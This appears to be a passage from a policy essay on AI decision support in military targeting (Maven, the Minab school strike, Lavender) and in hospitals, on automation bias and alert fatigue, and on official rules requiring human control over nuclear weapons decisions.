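The US armed forces now run much of their targeting through Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a common picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven used a built-in version of Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes.

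Maven therefore spans most of the six steps. An officer can look up a report, read a merged picture and accept a proposed weapon in the same program, with no obvious sign of where the software starts making judgements.

Use of Maven has spread quickly. In March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already used it and that the Pentagon planned to give it stable, long-term funding. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported more than 100,000 users by September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems.

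A single shared picture could prevent mix-ups like the one over track numbers on the *Vincennes*. But the officers in 1979 could reject a false picture because they had another way to reach the sensors. An organisation that closes its older systems needs to keep a separate route to the original reports, even if hardly anyone uses it on a normal day.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which builds on Maven. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department also says that the software does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

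This combines an information synthesis with an option list. Continuous scanning also lets the software influence when a commander looks at a problem, as well as what the commander sees. A commander who waits for an agent to raise a problem could miss whatever it doesn't flag, just as Skitka's students missed what their monitor didn't flag.

Some people outside the Pentagon are not satisfied with the promise of human control. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Defense One, 2026) reports continuing concern about how much power such AI agents have and who governs them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

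An article in War on the Rocks is more favourable to these tools but warns that officers may trust polished output that they did not produce and can't easily check. It also warns that staff who stop planning by hand may be unable to do so when the network fails. An enemy could exploit officers' trust with decoys and false signals, without touching the software. The article recommends that headquarters cut mainly staff who produce information and keep those with enough experience to challenge it. That seems sensible, although headquarters would also need another way to give junior officers the experience they used to gain by producing the analysis.

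### The school in Minab

The largest test of Maven so far has been the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media have reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

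The military's investigator submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon has not published it. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold it until after the November elections, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most information about the causes comes from anonymous officials, and different news organisations may have relied on some of the same people.

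The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media.

It is also fairly well established that old information led the US military to fire on the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Sources who spoke to the Washington Post (2026) supported that account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official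 target database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.

The original mistake was therefore in a static reference, and specialists had years to find it.

AI's role is much less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with its wrong classification and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Their account does not establish whether the software ranked the school highly or only kept it on a list that people had compiled. New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly says that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

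Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in recognising objects at roughly 60%, but that figure could easily mislead readers about Minab. According to published accounts, the school was on the target list because of a database entry, so even a perfect image-recognition system would have kept it off only if someone had used the system to recheck old targets.

The same officials say that some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If the officials are right, these people made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning to mean that the data were sound. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in them, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

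CNN's sources, however, said that the warnings did exist. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that the targeting platform had alerts telling users to verify old information again, and that commanders set them aside. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that, according to two sources, commanders did so for "expediency". If so, they relied too little on the computer's warnings, which is the reverse of automation bias.

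Both accounts may be true. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the warnings were in the two databases that supplied the target records. Commanders could have dismissed them there, while staff who worked in Maven assumed that a target without a warning had passed a check. The two errors have different remedies, so it matters which was more important. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. The feature would help staff who were relying on warnings much more than it would help commanders who had received one and were in a hurry.

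Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states its conclusion in its title. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. Speed is the more convincing part of the case against AI, since officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. But commanders could have used the hours they saved for checking, and the White House's demand for an overwhelming first day had shortened the schedule.

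The time pressure at Minab came from a decision that leaders could have changed, unlike the president's seven minutes in the running case. No enemy missile was in the air. In NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, draws this distinction between a rush to hit planned targets and the pressure of responding to an attack.

The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, the people most likely to look for a school, from ten to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. If each review took an hour, ten people working 40-hour weeks could check 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person would need about six months. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake, but the public evidence was easy to find.

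A similar error happened long before Maven. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that analysts had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency, and that the databases used to check targets did not show the embassy at the address it had occupied for three years. A mistake like Minab can therefore happen without AI. But AI may have made one more likely by helping a smaller staff approve many more targets, since even a list of 1,000 targets that is 99% correct contains ten errors.

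Better software could also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hope for software that automatically compares target records with public sources such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Cohen reports that, as of early July, Central Command had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, although a US official said the separate investigation had replaced it. Cohen's sources also said only a handful of officers could see the interview findings. People in the life-support experiments became more careful because of failures, which officers can't do if they never learn the details.

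### Lavender

Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* that the Israeli military had used software of that name to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. After staff checked a sample by hand and found Lavender about 90% accurate, the army gave officers broad permission to use its lists. Reviewers then often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

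The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the legal and military criteria. That would make Lavender a tool for information synthesis, whereas the officers described it as making recommendations that people rarely question.

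Both sides agree that a tool existed and that it combined intelligence about individuals. The reported review time and error rate depend on the officers' testimony. The Guardian published the allegations on the same day as +972 but relied on the same six people, so its article is not independent confirmation. The newspaper later reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of armed groups. The officer's account makes the military's denial harder to accept in full, but it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the results.

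If the officers' figures are right, and if the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people as militants. Confirming that a target is a man would catch very few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked would pass. The 10% figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. Some of Abraham's sources said the system could mark police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters.

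At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take roughly 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working ten-hour days could complete in a month. Ten minutes might still be too short to establish who someone was, but it would let an analyst look at some of the intelligence behind the name.

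## Records of routine use in hospitals

Hospital software logs each alert and the response to it, and the patient's later condition often shows whether the software or the staff were right. With Lavender, outsiders can't check how often the system was wrong or what its reviewers did with each name. The hospital decisions also affected real patients, unlike those in the simulated trauma cases. Much of the evidence concerns alerts that interrupt staff with a warning, and software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel.

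### Alerts that staff dismiss

When a doctor at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital prescribes a drug, software compares it with the patient's recorded allergies and interrupts the order if it finds a match. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports 101,492 of these alerts in 2023. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

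Most of these overrides were probably reasonable. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the prescribed drug after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, although a past dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it.

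More worryingly, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. They overrode about 98.9% of the others, so the severity of the reaction made almost no difference. Physicians at the hospital said informally that they often know when an alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

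Specialists call this loss of attention to warnings alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. Staff may have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones, or they may stop reacting to an alert they have seen many times. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert about a painkiller made an override more likely. Repetition may not fully explain this, because doctors have good reason to prescribe the drug again to a patient who has taken it without trouble.

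Sepsis alerts produce false alarms for another reason, which is that most of the patients they monitor don't have sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delay can be fatal, so hospitals use software to watch large numbers of patients for it. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Both departments used an alert from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and the patient developed sepsis within the next six hours in only 550 of those (7.6%).

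A short formula shows why the figure is so low:

share of alerts that are right = *sp* ÷ [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of patients with the condition (2.6% in Houston), *s* is the share of those patients who trigger the alert (14.7%) and *f* is the share of other patients who trigger it (4.7%). Patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 38 to one, so even if the alert had caught 90% of sepsis cases with the same rate of false alarms, only about a third of the alerts would have been right.

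Some of the alerts counted as wrong in Houston were correct about the patient but late. In 1,703 of the visits with an alert, the patient had sepsis outside the six-hour window, often before the alert appeared. The median warning time was zero minutes. A late alert can be useless to a doctor who has already started treatment.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the newer version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Evaluators usually keep only the highest score each patient received, and by that method 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When the researchers counted every prediction separately, 4% of the positive ones were right. Staff who see repeated warnings about the same patient may experience an accuracy closer to 4%, so the usual method can hide the burden on them.

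Staff may respond to few alerts for reasons other than carelessness. Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues (2023) report in *Alert to Action* that staff in 14 hospitals run by Ochsner Health acted on 8.7% of pop-up alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% in September, which put Ochsner in the top tenth of Epic's customers. Nurses answering the software's questions confirmed signs of possible sepsis in 237 patients. Staff started the treatment protocol for only 39 of them, but 182 of the others were already receiving suitable treatment.

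Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* likewise said that they dismissed alerts about patients they were already evaluating and alerts that interrupted urgent care.

### What happened when staff acted

Hospitals know less about what happens when staff follow incorrect output than when they override it. Software records overrides automatically, but someone has to investigate to discover that a doctor or nurse followed incorrect output.

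In 2013, staff at a San Francisco hospital made both errors when they gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the same institution, explains in *The Digital Doctor* (2015) that a colleague had entered the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. That colleague and a pharmacist both dismissed correct overdose alerts. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange but trusted the computer when a barcode scan confirmed that they matched the order. The scan did not test whether the order itself made sense. The boy had a seizure and recovered.

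SCREEN, a large randomised trial, gives a better idea of the overall balance between benefit and harm. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical research, five Saudi hospitals introduced visible sepsis alerts ward by ward, in random order, between 2019 and 2021. Until a ward's turn came, the software ran there silently. It applied a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and the visible alerts prompted staff to assess the patient at the bedside.

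Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts and 3.1% of those without died in hospital within 90 days. After adjusting for differences between wards and periods, the researchers estimated that the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Some adjustment was necessary because more wards had visible alerts as the COVID-19 pandemic went on. On admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of those without. But the estimated benefit depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right, because the raw death rates were almost the same.

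If the adjusted estimates are correct, visible alerts for 1,000 patients would prevent about five deaths. About seven more patients would need dialysis or a similar treatment, and one or two more would develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics make more likely. Some of the additional dialysis patients may have needed it only because they survived. The results don't show how many of the harms followed false alerts, but acting on a false alert can injure a patient, for example when unneeded antibiotics lead to this infection.

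Nurses in SCREEN acknowledged visible alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, so alert fatigue isn't inevitable. But acknowledging an alert doesn't mean the patient was treated. Only 14% of patients with visible alerts received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, though that was twice the share among patients with silent alerts.

Trials in emergency departments have also found faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital in which 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In a second randomised study, of 598 emergency patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in that group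 spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Involving a pharmacist may have contributed as much as the prediction.

Larger reductions in mortality come from less certain comparisons. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports on TREWS, a sepsis alert that monitored more than 590,000 patients across several hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded within three hours than when they did not. Response times were not randomly assigned, however, so clinicians may have responded fastest to patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat.

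### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything suspicious in the live image so that the doctor can inspect it at once. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals. At 42 randomly selected sites that received the software, the share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 other sites, it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. After accounting for that decline, doctors with the software found an adenoma in about one more patient in every 20.

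The benefit doesn't appear everywhere. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a randomised trial at expert centres in which the software made no significant difference for patients with an inherited risk of bowel cancer. The doctors there may have been missing too few adenomas for the software to help.

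Detection software that helps doctors while it is on could leave them performing worse than before when it is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did the examinations in both periods.

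The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so anything else that changed that winter could also have contributed.

More than the software changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed appointments for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who thought the extra work might explain the lower detection rate. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

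Doctors also found adenomas less often in examinations with AI, in 25.3% of them compared with 28.4% before they had any software. Either the software did not make up for a loss of skill, or part of the fall had another cause.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate without AI dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, which often happens when an unusually good period gives way to an ordinary one. They also argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much on their own in a few months. That makes other causes of a change in skill less likely, but it also makes a rapid loss of skill from AI less plausible. Doctors might instead have searched less carefully on days without the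 software because they had got used to its help.

Two later studies did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

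| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

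Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland could be temporary, since the doctors were still using AI on other days. Evidence from Japan counts against that explanation. Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years and 4,712 matched patients, though three years of extra practice could have hidden a small loss.

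In a later reply to critics, the Polish study team described the study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than reach firm conclusions. That seems right. The study justifies measuring performance without AI, but the six-point fall is a poor estimate of how much skill doctors lose. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software off. They also argue that doctors who search less may use the attention they save better elsewhere, which is safe only if they can still manage when the software fails.

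### From many patients to one decision

Alert fatigue is more likely to affect warning officers than a president. Officers may see many false alarms and never a real attack, so they could learn to expect every warning to be false. A president who has never received such a warning has had no chance to develop this fatigue. Officers could therefore give an alert too little attention, while the president could give the same alert too much.

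Doctors also have far more chances than a president to learn how an aid fails. If an aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, a doctor who uses it 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing it fail. A president who takes part in eight exercises during a four-year term has a 34% chance, unless the organisers plant an error.

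Doctors can repeat a task many times without getting useful feedback. They may learn within hours whether a patient has sepsis, but may not learn that they missed an adenoma until it becomes a cancer years later. Doctors who dismiss an allergy alert and see no reaction learn to dismiss the next one. Researchers linked thousands of records to find out how poorly some alerts performed, which no individual doctor could have done from memory.

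Armed forces could keep similar records of false alarms and exercises, but not of real nuclear attacks. To show with 95% confidence that an aid fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 cases in a row without a failure. The two Houston emergency departments together saw about 400 patients a day, whereas all 300 cases for a nuclear aid would be simulations.

Averages are relevant even to a decision made only once. If a president knew that an aid was right more often than the commander in crises of this kind, it would make sense to follow the aid. But a president would have no such figure, and little chance to correct a mistake. By contrast, a doctor can stop an antibiotic when a test rules out infection, and a hospital can change an alert that causes too many unnecessary treatments.

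The design of the more successful hospital aids is easier to transfer. Detection software marks a spot that the doctor can examine immediately, and the alert in SCREEN sent staff to the patient's bedside. A missile warning could prompt officers to make the kind of call that showed the 1979 alarm was false.

Warning teams would also benefit from practice without the aid, as would the commander, who would have to judge the evidence if the software failed. A president has much less of this skill to preserve, so planted errors would probably be a better use of the few exercises he or she attends.

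## What official rules on human control require

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, whatever AI they adopt. None of the promises described here rules out any of the six steps, but they differ in which actions a person must take part in. A few words can determine whether a rule covers only the president's order or also the summary and advice it was based on.

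### Informing, deciding and executing

The broadest US promise is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy. It commits the United States to keeping a person "in the loop" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Informing the president would seem to include assessing the warning, drafting options and recommending one. Software that sent its own summary of an attack straight to the president's screen would probably break this promise unless an officer checked the summary first.

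It is less clear how much the officer has to do. If merging the sensor data is a critical action, a person should take part in it. But nobody can merge data from more than 300 sensors by hand in three minutes, so the existing Pathfinder system would already break the rule under that interpretation. The government presumably thinks people need only assess the merged picture. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that "the loop" may not even include early-warning assessments or recommendations.

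McGuire, who first suggested such a commitment inside the White House, had a narrower aim. He says on ChinaTalk that in 2021 a national commission on AI recommended restrictions on using AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that people sometimes misstate this as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command and control. McGuire wants AI throughout warning and detection, with the president alone deciding whether to launch. The published sentence is broader because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

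Britain and France made their promises a few months before the Pentagon published its review. Lin reports that Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 guaranteed "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. A prime minister who accepted every machine recommendation without question would still formally be in political control. In July, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like the Pentagon's review, the paper covers actions critical to informing and executing a decision, but it promises "human control and involvement" in them rather than a human in the loop. Control implies that the person can change the result, whereas an officer might count as being in the loop just by clicking "approve".

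In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording permits AI to carry out every step up to and including a recommendation. Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, considers it a win that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence, but wouldn't call it an agreement.

The wording also matters after the president gives the order. Vaddi imagines a future in which the president approves one option and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack their targets without further approval. If those weapons were nuclear, a person would still have decided to use them, as the Biden–Xi statement requires. The US review would also require a person to take part in the critical actions that carry out the decision.

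### Acts of Congress and talks between leaders

In December 2024 Congress put a statement on AI into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. Only Congress can repeal a law, whereas a new administration can replace a posture review. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It doesn't mention informing those decisions, so software could supply everything the president knew when giving an order, though people would have to act to carry it out. The section is also weaker than a ban, because it says "should" and its heading, given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, calls it a "sense of Congress", a phrase lawmakers use for stating a view.

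The section's text protects a human action, which a person can perform without exercising much judgement. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, describes its effect more generously in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying that it allows AI in early warning while maintaining human judgement over the use of nuclear weapons.

A 2026 bill would tighten the rules on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office says the bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate them. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises the ban as applying to AI that executes a launch, so the bill would not extend the rules to AI that gives advice.

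Congress may add other rules through the defence authorisation act for 2027. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed its version on 22 July with a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents. Such reports would be most useful if they covered cases where people followed wrong advice, as well as software faults. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill.

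Diplomats have made even less progress. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Shortly before the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* cited a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three countries were seeking a commitment to human control. But the full text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and doesn't mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Trump said afterwards he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

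The table compares the main US, British, French and Chinese texts.

| Text | What people must control or do | Effect on the six steps |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Take part in critical actions that inform or execute the president's decision | Permits all six, with a person involved in the critical actions |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Keep political control of the weapons | Permits all six |
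| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Control critical actions that inform or execute a decision | Permits all six, with people controlling the critical actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Permits all six |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carry out the president's order | Permits all six |
| AI Guardrails Act, proposed in 2026 | Launch and detonate the weapons | Permits all six |

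### Judgement or presence

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Lin finds this phrase more reassuring than "in the loop" because, even without a fixed definition, it makes people ask what the human is supposed to do.

A rule that a human must be in the loop requires a person between the computer's output and the action. The directive is about what the person contributes, and doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. A commander could judge that conditions were right for switching an air defence battery to automatic mode, then let it fire at anything that met its criteria. That might satisfy the directive, even though nobody would be in the loop for individual shots.

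In another way, the directive's standard is more demanding than having a human in the loop. According to the Israeli officers, the people who reviewed Lavender's suggestions spent 20 seconds on each name. They were in the loop, but few outsiders would call that an appropriate level of judgement. The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, so it can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive is also about weapons, and doesn't cover how a president or a target planner should use software that only gives advice.

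An equivalent rule for nuclear advice would need to be more specific. For example, it could require the head of Strategic Command to record a recommendation before seeing the software's. In an exercise, inspectors could check whether the commander had done so, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether the commander's judgement had been "appropriate".

### Automation bias in European law

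Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, border control and emergency medical triage, and many that are part of regulated medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias in themselves, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision.

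The Article therefore covers both information synthesis and recommendations but forbids neither. Its awareness requirement may not achieve much. The students in the life-support experiment knew the aid could be wrong, but a third or more of them still accepted its wrong diagnosis. A stronger provision in the same Article applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

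None of this applies to nuclear command, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For hospitals, the rules may take effect later than planned. The original timetable applied the high-risk rules to listed uses such as triage from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

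### Limits on functions, and separate sources

Specialists who want more than a promise of human control disagree about what to add. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants sorted uses of AI by function and thought research and development might carry less risk, while decision support could carry extreme risk. The report's policy options include narrowly defined roles for decision aids and "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a tool moved into a more sensitive role.

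A rule separating information synthesis from option lists would address the problem of small steps, because a contractor could not add a "suggest responses" button to a warning display as a routine update. But the rule would be easy to bypass if it covered only nuclear systems. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Michael Depp say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The first AI to influence a nuclear decision may therefore be an ordinary intelligence tool whose summary ends up in the president's briefing. To cover such a tool, the rule would have to apply to any software that contributes to the briefing.

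Lin's example of an automated chain from sensors to recommendation shows why a president also needs information from outside the software. Participants at the Federation's meeting likewise wanted redundant systems wherever AI might increase nuclear risk. A government could require radar and satellite officers to report to the president separately by voice, even when a screen shows the merged picture. Two reports of 20 seconds each would take about a tenth of the seven minutes for deliberation. They would be much less useful if both officers read from the same software.

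Testing is another gap. Participants described AI models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate of quality is little evidence of how well a model will work in a particular use. The Federation of American Scientists wants realistic tests of people and software together, including false alarms and enemy attempts to manipulate the system. These tests would be most informative for warning officers and commanders, who can take part often.

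### Buying time with different forces

Changing the nuclear forces, for example by giving up silo-based missiles, as Lin suggests, could give a president far more time than any software. The Department of Defense sees less need for change. Its review says that US forces can withstand a first attack, that the country doesn't rely on launching while under attack, and that the most plausible crises would leave time for full deliberation. In *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes the first point but objects that the way the forces are set up could still leave a president only ten minutes to decide.

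The review also argues against taking the missiles off alert. It reasons that if they needed hours or days of preparation before launch, an enemy might be more tempted to attack them first, or might raise its own readiness to put pressure on the United States. Congress has made it harder to remove the missiles altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that the defence authorisation act for 2026 wrote a minimum of 400 deployed missiles and 450 launch facilities into permanent law.

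A president could still decide in advance not to launch on warning alone, because a requirement to keep a minimum number of missiles doesn't oblige anyone to fire them. The country could lose most of its silo-based missiles, but submarines at sea could still retaliate. This policy would make a rushed recommendation much less dangerous, because the president could wait to see whether any warheads landed.

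Some people also want delay for diplomatic reasons. One speaker at the Federation's meeting argued that slow exchanges through human channels can calm a crisis. On this view, software that saves three minutes helps only if leaders use that time to check and talk.

### The case for more AI

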